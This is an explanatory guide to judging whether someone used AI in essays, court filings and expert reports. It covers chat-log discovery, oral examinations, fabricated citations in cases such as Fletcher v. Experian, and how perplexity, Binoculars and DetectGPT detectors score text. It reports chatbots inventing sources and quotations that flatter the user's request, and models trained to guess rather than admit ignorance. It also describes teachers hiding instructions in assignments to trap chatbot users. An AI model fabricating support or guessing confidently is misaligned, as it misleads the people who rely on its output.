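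If the disputed paragraph is in the chat log, the reader needs to check where it first appears. The chatbot produced it if it first appears in one of the chatbot's replies. If the user first pasted it in with a request to correct the commas, they already had it, and the log may support their version of events. The reader also needs to know who else uses the chatbot account. An empty history doesn't prove that the person worked without AI, because they may have used another chatbot or deleted the chat.

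### Obtaining chat logs through the courts

A university panel can ask a student for chat logs but cannot compel OpenAI to produce them. In American litigation, each side can use discovery before trial to demand relevant material from the other and to subpoena outsiders. English courts have a narrower process called disclosure.

American courts treat chat logs much like emails, according to *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026). In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company in 2025 to hand over millions of anonymised ChatGPT logs, and the order was upheld in January 2026 after an objection. But she refused to make the New York Times hand over logs of its own AI use, because they were not relevant to the central issue and reviewing more than 80,000 entries would, by the court's estimate, have taken over 1,300 hours. When a client claims that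 a chatbot wrote a freelancer's article, the freelancer's logs are central to the case. A request covering one article and the weeks in which the freelancer wrote it would also take far less time to answer.

Attorney–client privilege may block a request for confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine may block a request for material prepared for litigation. In 2026, courts disagreed about how far work-product protection extends to chats with an AI.

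| Ruling in 2026 | Whose chats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February | A plaintiff representing herself | Protected |
| *United States v. Heppner*, February | A criminal defendant acting without his lawyers' direction | Not protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | A litigant without a lawyer | Protected, except for the name of the AI tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, June | A business principal whose side had lawyers | Protected, except for case materials shared with ChatGPT |
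| *Assini v. Hayward*, June | A defendant representing himself | Protected; subpoena to OpenAI quashed |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, November | An expert witness and her team | Prompts must be disclosed |

Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording the chats. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that attorney–client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect chats and disclose them to third parties. Heppner's use of Claude on his own initiative also weakened his claim to privilege and defeated his claim to work-product protection, which in Rakoff's view exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

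Sohyon Warner, who was suing without a lawyer, resisted a demand for everything about her use of AI in the case. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* reports her argument that her opponents "cannot discover what I think; that's my thought process". The court agreed. In *Morgan*, the protection did not cover the identity of the tool, so an opponent could still learn which chatbot the litigant had used (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026).

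The Texas court in *Tate Group* went further by protecting a party who had lawyers. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge read the chats privately before ruling and rejected the argument that sharing information with ChatGPT automatically gives up work-product protection. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that the Texas rule expressly covers material prepared by a party, not only by a lawyer, but warns that an opponent can overcome the protection by showing a substantial need for the material.

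Expert witnesses have much less protection. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, was an expert for an environmental group suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal. Her team used an OpenAI model to select documents for her to review. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Farrish ordered the group to disclose the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls this apparently the first federal decision of its kind. Farrish wrote that an expert's "methodology is fair ground for discovery", according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. A district judge upheld the order in November and added that an expert's report must disclose the basis for the expert's opinions, which in this case included the prompts. But nobody had kept a complete record of them, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just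 Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

The kind of work in dispute therefore greatly affects whether the prompts can be obtained. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay, or a freelancer who asks it for an article, is not preparing for litigation, so neither protection should normally apply if the dispute later reaches court. The other side can probably obtain an expert's prompts too. Prompts for legal briefs are the hardest to obtain, because drafting a brief is litigation work. The *Assini* subpoena, which sought the prompts behind court filings, failed.

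Asking the chatbot's provider for the log may also raise issues under the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law that restricts when online services can release users' messages. How the Act applies to chatbots is not settled. OpenAI cited it in trying to keep a user's chats sealed in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but lost on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). That ruling concerned public access to records already in the case, so it does not settle whether an accuser can subpoena chats from a provider. Demanding the log from the user is usually simpler. The accuser's first letter should ask the user to preserve it, and Susskind advises lawyers to mention chat histories expressly in such letters.

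### Oral examinations and supervised rewrites

A viva works best when the examiner asks about choices the author would have had to make. The examiner might ask why the student used this case study, where they found the third source, and what they argued in an earlier draft. Questions about the essay's main points are less useful, because someone who studied a generated essay the night before could answer them. CELT (2026), a teaching centre at the University of Kentucky, suggests telling students in the syllabus or assignment instructions that staff may ask to meet them.

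There is little controlled evidence on how well vivas separate authors from non-authors. A proper test would question people whose authorship the researchers already knew, then count how many authors were wrongly doubted and how many non-authors were wrongly believed. Students may struggle to explain even work they wrote themselves. In 2021, Lehtinen and colleagues reported that a third of the students on an introductory programming course struggled to explain code they had just submitted. Some may have copied it, but the study came out before ChatGPT. Students questioned about an essay weeks later have also had time to forget it.

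Examiners' impressions of whether someone is lying are unreliable. In 2006, Bond and DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Examiners should judge the author's answers against points they wrote down beforehand, and ignore nervousness and lack of eye contact.

In a supervised rewrite, the person writes something similar while someone watches. CELT calls direct observation the only concrete way to verify whether someone used AI during an assessment, but watching the person write a second piece does not show how they produced the first. A one-hour answer written without sources will usually be rougher than an essay that took three weeks, so the comparison is fairer if the person gets similar sources, their usual software and plenty of time. Another method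 is to delete words from the disputed text and ask the person to restore them. In 1982 Glatt and Haertel found that people who had written their text did better at this than people who had copied it, but their study long predates chatbots.

Both methods can wrongly count against people who write better than they speak or perform under pressure. A student working in a second language may have used a dictionary to choose words that they cannot recall in an interview. A stammer, severe anxiety or a memory problem can also make it hard for a genuine author to answer questions. English universities have to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students, which might mean sending the questions in advance or accepting written answers. An interpreter or a companion may help too. Using keystroke data instead can also be unfair. Davalos and Zhang note that first- and second-language writers pause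 differently, and want false positive rates measured for each group before anyone uses the data.

### Pressured confessions

An admission usually ends the case, but pressing for one can make it weaker evidence. In 2005 Russano and colleagues tested the effect of pressure by accusing students of cheating on a problem they were supposed to solve alone, knowing which of them had cheated. Without special tactics, 46 per cent of the guilty students and 6 per cent of the innocent ones signed a confession. When the interviewer played down the offence and offered a deal, 87 per cent of the guilty and 43 per cent of the innocent signed. Guilty students were nearly eight times as likely as innocent ones to confess without these tactics, but only about twice as likely with them.

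An innocent student who fears expulsion may confess if a tutor says that everyone uses ChatGPT and that a student who admits it early will lose only a few marks. The panel should keep a full record of the interview and check whether the admission contains details that the interviewer did not supply. A student who names the chatbot, identifies the paragraphs and produces the matching chat has given much stronger evidence than one who signs a prepared statement.

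### *Khoury v. Intermountain* and questioning under oath

In an American deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial while a court reporter records every word. The lawyer can follow up a vague answer immediately, and a deliberate lie about something important can be perjury. English civil cases rarely have an equivalent, so most questioning happens at trial, although parties can send written questions to each other's experts.

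A deposition can reveal that an expert used AI to help draft a report, as happened in *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah case about allegedly false bills to the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. The plaintiffs' expert gave an opinion on whether certain charges were lawful. According to *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025), the plaintiffs learned only at his deposition that he had used ChatGPT to help draft his report, which apparently contained many misquotations and wrong citations.

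The plaintiffs immediately asked to replace him. The defendants called the report "fraudulent" and asked the court to exclude him and award them costs. The court paused the case in August 2025 and dismissed it on 30 September, without objection from either side, before deciding any of those requests. So no judge ruled on whether the report was fraudulent or whether using ChatGPT was enough to exclude it.

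A witness who admits using AI may still be unable to explain what it did. In the 2024 New York trust case *In re Weber*, an expert had checked his damages calculations with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried Copilot, got a different figure each time, and found the expert's calculations untrustworthy. The expert's inability to remember counted against the reliability of his work, whether or not he was hiding anything.

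It is useful to ask the witness first how they produced each part, then which programs they had open, and only then whether they used AI. The last question should cover AI features in word processors and search engines, including search summaries like those at issue in *Ayinde*.

### When evasion or missing records count against someone

A tribunal draws an adverse inference when it treats someone's silence, evasive answer or missing record as evidence against them. The English Court of Appeal set out the main limits in *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), where a doctor had not given evidence. There must already be some evidence on the point, and the court should not draw the inference if it accepts the reason for the silence. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the US Supreme Court similarly allowed prison disciplinary officials to consider an inmate's silence alongside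 other evidence.

In an AI case, it is fair to draw an inference against someone who fails to answer a question only if they understood it and could reasonably be expected to know the answer. The inference is fair if a student cannot say where an invented source came from, particularly if they submitted the essay last week, but not if they cannot remember why they chose a particular adjective. Evasion can itself be misconduct when someone owes the tribunal candour, as the lawyer did in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeal over a faulty brief.

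Missing records also need careful interpretation. Many people never turn on version history, and a student whom nobody told to keep drafts has broken no duty by losing them. Deleting a chat the day after receiving an accusation is more suspicious. In US federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert's AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that a company can also lose its expert if AI materials are not preserved or disclosed.

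Even a proven lie is not always evidence of guilt. Innocent people also lie out of panic or shame, so under *R v Lucas* (1981), an English criminal case, a lie supports the prosecution only if it was deliberate, concerned something that mattered to the case, and came from a fear of the truth about the offence. A student who asked ChatGPT a permitted question about grammar may deny opening it for fear that the question will look like cheating.

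## Errors and leftovers that point to a chatbot

An accuser who cannot get drafts or chat logs can still examine the work itself. The marks that chatbots leave are strong evidence only if they are rare in human writing. The table ranks the main signs by how rare they are there.

| Sign, strongest first | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's reply, or the user's request, left in the text | The person asked only for permitted corrections, or a co-author pasted it in |
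| Codes and link tags that AI tools add | The person used a chatbot to search and wrote the text unaided |
| A source that does not exist | The person copied the reference from another document or a search summary |
| An invented quotation from a real source | The person's notes had a paraphrase in quotation marks |
| A real source that does not support the claim | Careless reading |
| Facts or methods outside the assigned material | Wider reading, an earlier course or a tutor |
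| Favourite chatbot words and formatting | Habit, a template or a style guide |

Wikipedia's editors similarly limit their rule for quickly deleting unreviewed AI pages to the most objective signs, such as text addressed to a chatbot's user and references that do not exist. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists many others, but editors may not use the rule based on those alone.

### Chatbot phrases and link tags

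The clearest leftover is a sentence that makes sense only as part of a conversation with a chatbot. In *Jarrus v. Governor*, a Michigan case, a mother and son filed an objection to a magistrate judge's warning about AI, and the objection contained the words "Here's the revised Paragraph 2". The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions* (2025) reports that the district judge called the phrase clearly AI-generated and fined them $300 each over three misrepresented cases. The phrase proves only that a chatbot revised a paragraph, and someone may have written the first version without help.

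Some teachers set a trap by using white text on a white background to hide an instruction in the assignment, such as to mention a banana in an essay on an unrelated topic. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot and doesn't read the answer may hand in an essay that mentions a banana. But a blind student's screen reader will read the hidden instruction aloud, and that student may follow it.

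ChatGPT often adds "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the links it gives, so that websites can count the visitors it sends them. A tagged link in a bibliography means someone probably found the page through ChatGPT, which many courses allow. ChatGPT has also left codes such as "turn0search0" in its answers since February 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A code in the middle of a sentence is better evidence than a tagged link, because it usually means someone copied the answer itself. Stray asterisks around words are weaker evidence, because they come from Markdown, a formatting system used by many note-taking apps as well as chatbots.

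### Why chatbots invent sources

A language model produces probable wording without checking whether a source exists, so some of its references are false. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained why more training text does not fix this. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but an obscure article's page numbers follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training text. The researchers argued that if a fifth of such patternless facts, birthdays for example, appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

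Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average (0.1 − 0.9), and the model would do better to decline. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on short factual questions. One declined 1 per cent of them and got 75 per cent wrong, while the other declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. Their shares of right answers were nearly the same, at 24 and 22 per cent.

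A chatbot may also invent support because the request assumes it exists, as when a lawyer asks for a case supporting some proposition. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) notes that these inventions often favour the user. In its example, from a Kansas patent case, someone told ChatGPT to write a judge's order refusing to strike out an expert report, with supporting case law, and ChatGPT attributed helpful but false statements to a real case. A source that supports the disputed sentence unusually well is therefore a good one to check first.

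### How often models and people get sources wrong

In 2025 Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 references, 35 (20 per cent) did not exist. The rate of fabricated references was 6 per cent for depression, which is heavily studied, and nearly 30 per cent for two less-studied disorders. About 45 per cent of the real references contained errors, most often in the DOI, an article's permanent identifier.

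Tools that search a database before answering also make mistakes. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research products and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of responses, counting both false answers and those that cited a real source for a claim it did not support. The tests date from 2024, so the figures do not describe current products, but *Brooks v. Lowes*, a ruling from May 2026, involves the same kind of error. A lawyer used Anthropic's Claude to generate a brief, had a law clerk review it, then relied on Claude to correct it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) takes its title from the order, in which the judge found misquoted or mischaracterised precedent.

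Misused real sources may now be a more common problem than fake ones. Wiki Education, which helps university classes write Wikipedia articles, examined articles that an AI-text detector had flagged. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, only 7 per cent had fake sources, but more than two-thirds cited a real source for information it did not contain.

People often make that mistake too. In 2025 Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies of medical papers and found that about 17 per cent of references did not properly support the claim they were cited for, and about 8 per cent were seriously wrong. At that rate, a human-written article with ten references has about a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one serious error, if errors are independent. The Wiki Education figure counts articles rather than references, so it is less damning than it looks. An accuser should report what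 share of a work's references fail, since one or two failures are normal.

Small bibliographic errors, such as a wrong year or page number, are even less informative and are hardly evidence of AI. A 2008 review by Wager and Middleton found that typically nearly 40 per cent of journal references contained some error, not far from the 45 per cent for GPT-4o's references to real sources.

People cited non-existent sources before chatbots, too. "The art of writing a scientific article", a made-up example in a publisher's formatting instructions, collected hundreds of citations, apparently because authors forgot to delete it. There appears to be no good data on how often students or lawyers cited non-existent works before ChatGPT. The New York State Bar Association's article treats invented cases as more likely to come from AI than from a person, but notes that lawyers have always distorted real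 ones.

To check a suspect reference, the accuser should look up the title, then the journal volume and page where it should appear, and finally ask the supposed author. Asking a chatbot is no use, because it may describe any case it is asked about, real or not. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reports that in a Wyoming injury case, Walmart and its co-defendant could not find the cited cases in legal databases but could find some on ChatGPT. The lawyers who had cited them admitted that their firm's AI tool had produced them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the lawyers gave the court purported copies of the fake opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

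Checking every reference is also important. A New York lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable* argued that "only" 14 of 60 cited cases were hallucinations. Someone who checked three of those 60 at random would have had a 44 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

### Unexpected facts, favourite words and formatting

A fact or method from outside the course is a weak sign, as in the Minnesota case of *Yang v. Neprash*, because students read other books and remember other courses. It is mainly useful as something to ask about in a viva. The sign is stronger when the material is false as well as unexpected. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order naming people who were not parties to the case, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). The order also relied on statements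 from four people whose declarations were not in the court file, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks rulings on AI. Wingate first called the problems clerical errors. Outsiders suspected AI, and in October 2025 he confirmed to a US senator that a law clerk, not Wingate himself, had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in drafting the order.

Chatbots' favourite words are the weakest evidence against one person, though they are some of the best evidence about AI use in general. A 2025 study by Kobak and colleagues covered more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. In 2024, "delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected from the earlier trend, and hundreds of other words also suddenly became more common. From this excess, the researchers estimated that a language model had processed at least 13.5 per cent of that year's abstracts.

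The method works for a large collection but fails for one text, as an invented example shows. Suppose a word appears in 2 per cent of human abstracts and 20 per cent of AI-assisted ones, and that 10,000 of 100,000 abstracts are AI-assisted.

- The word appears in 1,800 of the 90,000 human abstracts and 2,000 of the 10,000 AI-assisted ones, which makes 3,800 in all.
- If nobody had used AI, it would have appeared in about 2,000, give or take a hundred. The excess is far too large to be chance.
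- An abstract containing the word still has only a 53 per cent chance of being AI-assisted (2,000 out of 3,800), and 8,000 AI-assisted abstracts do not contain it at all.

Finding several such words in one text is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person with a taste for formal prose may use all of them. The lists also go out of date. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common in papers after people publicised it as a sign of AI in early 2024. Alex Reinhart, a statistician who studies how models write, has found that some patterns in the writing of earlier ChatGPT versions have become less common or disappeared, according to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*. People also pick up words from what they read, and much of that now comes from chatbots. Em dashes, bold type and frequent subheadings are weak evidence too, because they are available in most word processors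 and part of many house styles.

### *Fletcher v. Experian*: inference by elimination

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) made the most thorough judicial attempt to infer AI use from errors. She sits on the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A trial judge had ordered Shawn Jaffer, a lawyer in a credit-reporting case, and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees, and Jaffer appealed. Only Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, signed the reply brief.

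In December 2025 the court ordered her to explain 16 invented quotations and 5 other misstatements. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to nine real cases and the other to a brief by the opposing party, the lender Bridgecrest. It also said that a 1983 decision had reversed an award of sanctions, when it had upheld one, and that nobody had served a formal motion for sanctions, when Bridgecrest had.

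Hersh replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and asked her more questions, including which versions she meant. She named six services, and the court checked them.

| Service Hersh named | Result of the court's check |
|---|---|
| Google Scholar | No case summaries, so no summary to copy from |
| CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw | Summaries exist, but none contains the false quotations or claims |
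| Casetext and vLex | Both are generative AI products |

Hersh's innocent explanation failed for the first four services, and the other two involved AI. She could not identify any of the "paraphrased summaries" that she said had misled her. She also could not explain the false statements about her own case, namely the invented Bridgecrest quotation and the denial that anyone had served the motion. A library of published judgments could not have caused those errors.

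When the court asked directly about AI, she admitted using it, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Elrod did not believe that this was all. She found that Hersh had used AI to draft "a substantial portion—if not all" of the brief and had failed to check it. She also thought it likely that Hersh had used AI to write her response to the court's order. The court fined Hersh $2,500 and said that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more open. (The appeal itself went well for Jaffer. The court had set aside the $33,000 order in January.)

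The elimination worked because Hersh named her sources, which gave the court a short list to check. Her admission that she had used AI then removed the main remaining doubt. The finding about *how much* AI wrote is less secure. A chatbot asked to reorganise a draft can also reword quotations or add new ones, so it is hard to tell from the errors whether AI drafted the text or heavily edited it. A version saved before the AI edit could have settled that, but the judgment does not mention one. The court relied instead on the number of errors and on Hersh's evasive answers. That seems enough to show that AI caused the errors, but not quite enough to show who wrote the rest.

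### A Mississippi judge who was "highly suspicious"

Two months earlier, Judge Sharion Aycock had stopped short of such a finding. Greta Kemp Martin, a lawyer for Disability Rights Mississippi, had filed three documents containing three non-existent cases and six false quotations. She denied using AI. According to *The $20,000 Hallucination* (2025), a local blog post that quotes the order at length, Martin said she had copied from her own notes, in which short case summaries were in quotation marks. She produced the notes, but had revised them after the court demanded an explanation and no longer had the original.

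Notes like these could explain false quotations, but they don't easily explain cases that never existed. Aycock didn't believe Martin's explanation for the mistakes and was "highly suspicious" that AI had generated the citations, partly because some combined parts of real cases, a pattern other courts had linked to AI.

Aycock did not turn that suspicion into a finding. She found that Martin had acted in bad faith by later claiming, knowingly and to mislead the court, that the false quotations did not change what the cited cases had decided. She ordered Martin to pay $20,883 towards the other side's legal fees and take a course on hallucinated citations, and ordered that she be reported to the state bar. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025), could easily lead a reader to conclude that the judge had found that Martin used AI.

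In June 2026 the same judge went further in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. After both sides filed briefs with hallucinated citations, she removed all four lawyers and blamed their "practice of blindly relying on technology", Steptoe reports.

### Two suspicions that proved right

Most inferences of AI use are never independently checked. An exception is *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, in which the expert whose work was questioned provided the check himself. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, had given a sworn statement for the state. The challengers' lawyers told the court that the statement cited a non-existent study by "Huang, Zhang, Wang", and that a model like ChatGPT had probably generated the reference.

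Hancock then confirmed that he had used GPT-4o in drafting, and that his statement cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. Government Technology's *Judge Blasts Stanford AI Expert's Credibility Over Fake, AI-Created Sources* reports his explanation that he had typed "cite" to remind himself to add a reference, and the chatbot apparently took it as an instruction. The judge found his account plausible and did not believe that he had cited fake sources intentionally. She still excluded his evidence because the fake citations had destroyed his credibility, according to U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Kohls v. Ellison*. Hancock stood by his opinions, and nobody showed that the AI had supplied them. The fake reference correctly indicated that he had used a chatbot, but it did not show how much of the statement was his own.

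The second case is a report that the Australian government commissioned from Deloitte, a consultancy, on the country's system for penalising welfare claimants. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. In August 2025 a journalist sent the government a list that included two books the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. The report also gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point that, according to the journalist's enquiry, the article argued against. Fortune (2025) also reports a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

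Deloitte at first told its client that the errors were only "poorly transcribed" references. Letters that the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that on 2 September, Deloitte told a different department it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte said these tools had likely contributed to the errors. The client had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but said that nobody had told it AI was behind the false references. It demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaching its own policy on telling clients about AI.

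When a corrected report appeared, Rudge said that AI was "no longer a 'strong hypothesis'" because Deloitte had confessed in the methodology section, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025). He was right that AI had caused the errors, but that section was poor evidence for it. Deloitte's covering letter shows that the section's new wording recorded the *agreed* use of AI in the technical work, while the admission about the references was in the earlier letter. An accuser who finds a disclosure of AI use should check which task it covers before treating it as a confession.

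These confirmed cases do not show how often such inferences are right. People hear about a correct suspicion when someone confesses, but a wrongly accused author may never disprove the accusation.

### Why courts often leave the question open

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A false citation can breach that duty whether a person or an AI produced it. In *Hill v. Auto Club*, a Mississippi magistrate judge did not decide whether a litigant without a lawyer had used AI, but told her that citing fake opinions would violate the rule either way. In 2026, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee similarly treated more than 24 fake citations as misconduct in themselves. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the court could still ask who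 had written the briefs and whether they had used AI, because legal privilege did not protect the answers.

This approach also avoids the need to rule out that a person made up the material. In *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, the judge suggested that a litigant had deliberately made up precedents when she could not find real ones. Some courts infer AI use from weak evidence when nobody objects. In *University Mall v. Okorie*, a judge thought a litigant had probably used AI because the litigant produced filings so quickly. The litigant did not dispute this, and the filings also contained hallucinated citations, but a person with a good template can work quickly too.

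A university can take the same shortcut if its rules forbid fabricated references, since it then needs to prove only that the sources are false and whatever state of mind the rule requires. But if the charge is secret use of AI, or lying about it, the university still has to prove that AI was involved. Lawyers' denials can also matter. The Ninth Circuit criticised two immigration lawyers for passing off hallucinations as typing errors when it suspended them in *LNU v. Blanche* in June 2026.

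Databases of fake citations include cases where AI use was never proven, because so many rulings leave the question open. The best known, *AI Hallucination Cases* by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the 587 American entries that Vaquill counted as involving lawyers, 321 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified".

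Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers were using AI, and more judges and opponents were looking for mistakes, so the rise does not mean that models were getting worse. Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate without knowing how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

### Whether better models weaken this evidence

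The errors are changing. The brief in *Mata* cited cases that did not exist, but every case Hersh misquoted was real. Elrod wrote that false quotations and false statements about real cases are now a common form of the problem. Invented cases still appear, though. The papers in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeal decided in 2026, contained 23 fake citations.

An error can become rarer in AI-written essays and still be strong evidence when it appears. Suppose that half of AI-written essays contained an invented source, against one in a thousand human ones (these figures are again hypothetical). The error would be 500 times as common in AI essays. If better models cut the AI share to 5 per cent, it would still be 50 times as common, so finding an invented source would remain strong evidence. But it would appear in a tenth as many AI essays, and flawless references would be almost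 no evidence of who wrote an essay. A student can already produce an AI-written essay with flawless references by checking each one.

Misused real sources are weaker evidence of AI use than invented ones. If 70 per cent of AI essays and 40 per cent of human essays contained at least one misused source, the error would be less than twice as common in the AI essays. Invented quotations fall somewhere in between. It is easy to check whether the quoted words appear in the source, and an honest writer who mistakenly put a paraphrase in quotation marks may still have the notes that show how it happened. One such quotation in a long essay could easily be a human mistake, but 16 in a single brief are much harder to explain that way.

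A careless author may also copy a fake reference from a published paper without opening a chatbot. Judgments, news reports and databases now repeat many of them, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how legal databases represent these non-existent authorities. Before relying on a fake reference as evidence, an accuser should therefore search for earlier appearances of it with the same mistakes, as the barrister's solicitors did in *Ayinde*. If an older article contains the reference, the accused may have copied it from there, and the accuser can ask whether the accused had read that article.

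## How AI-text detectors and watermarks produce a score

An AI-written essay with flawless references and no stray codes may still have a statistical pattern in its wording. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Most commercial detectors, including Turnitin's, are classifiers trained on many examples of AI and human text. A watermark detector checks for a pattern that the AI provider deliberately added, and normally needs the provider's secret key.

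### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can use one to score a text that already exists. The program goes through the text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually appears. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one measure of how unpredictable the text is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L)

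L is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given everything before it. An example is the sentence "The court dismissed the appeal", with invented probabilities and each word counted as one token.

| Token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| court | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| dismissed | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| appeal | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The last column adds up to 8.40, or 1.68 per token, so the sentence's perplexity is exp(1.68), or about 5.4. On average, predicting each word was as uncertain as choosing between 5.4 equally likely words. If the sentence ended in "parrot", with a probability of 0.00001, its perplexity would be about 46.

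Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity is a sign of AI. But people write predictably too, especially in legal boilerplate or in a second language. An odd request can also make AI text look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request, a detector rates "capybara" and "astrophysics" in one passage as improbable, so the answer looks human.

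### Comparing two models, or a text with altered copies

Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for odd subject matter by using two closely related models. One scores the text in the usual way. The program then calculates how improbable one model's predictions for each next word are, on average, under the other, a quantity called cross-perplexity. The final score is a ratio:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

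A strange topic raises both numbers, so dividing one by the other largely cancels its effect. A person's word choices should still differ from a model's predictions more than the two models' predictions differ from each other, which gives human writing a higher ratio. The capybara passage had higher perplexity than the average human text, but its ratio was 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI.

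The ratio measures how easily a model like the detector's could have produced a text, not whether a model did produce it. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the AI range, because models have seen it so often that they can predict it. Three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested scored as AI. Random strings of tokens scored well inside the human range.

DetectGPT, described by Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself:

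1. A second model replaces short spans of words, about 15 per cent of the text in the main experiment, and repeats this to make up to 100 altered copies.
2. The scoring model calculates the log-probability of the original and of each copy.
3. The program subtracts the copies' average from the original's figure and divides by the copies' standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.

A model's own output usually sits near a peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, while changes to human text may raise or lower its probability. Suppose an AI passage has a log-probability of −240 and its altered copies average −252, with a standard deviation of 4. The score is the drop divided by the standard deviation, 12/4, or 3. A human passage at −280 whose altered copies average −281, with the same standard deviation, scores only 0.25.

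Making and scoring so many copies is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes a faster version that compares probabilities at each token instead. The method also works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, but outsiders often cannot get a commercial chatbot's token probabilities and have to use a substitute model, which may be several years older. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, attribute these free tools' poor results on text from newer chatbots to such old substitutes. Most of these researchers work for GPTZero, which sells a competing detector.

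### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier on texts they have labelled "human" or "AI", using software that adjusts it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. GPTZero's training collection contains about 16 million news articles, 8 million web articles and 1.25 million academic documents, but only 234,000 essays. The company collects public texts and prompts popular chatbots to write new ones.

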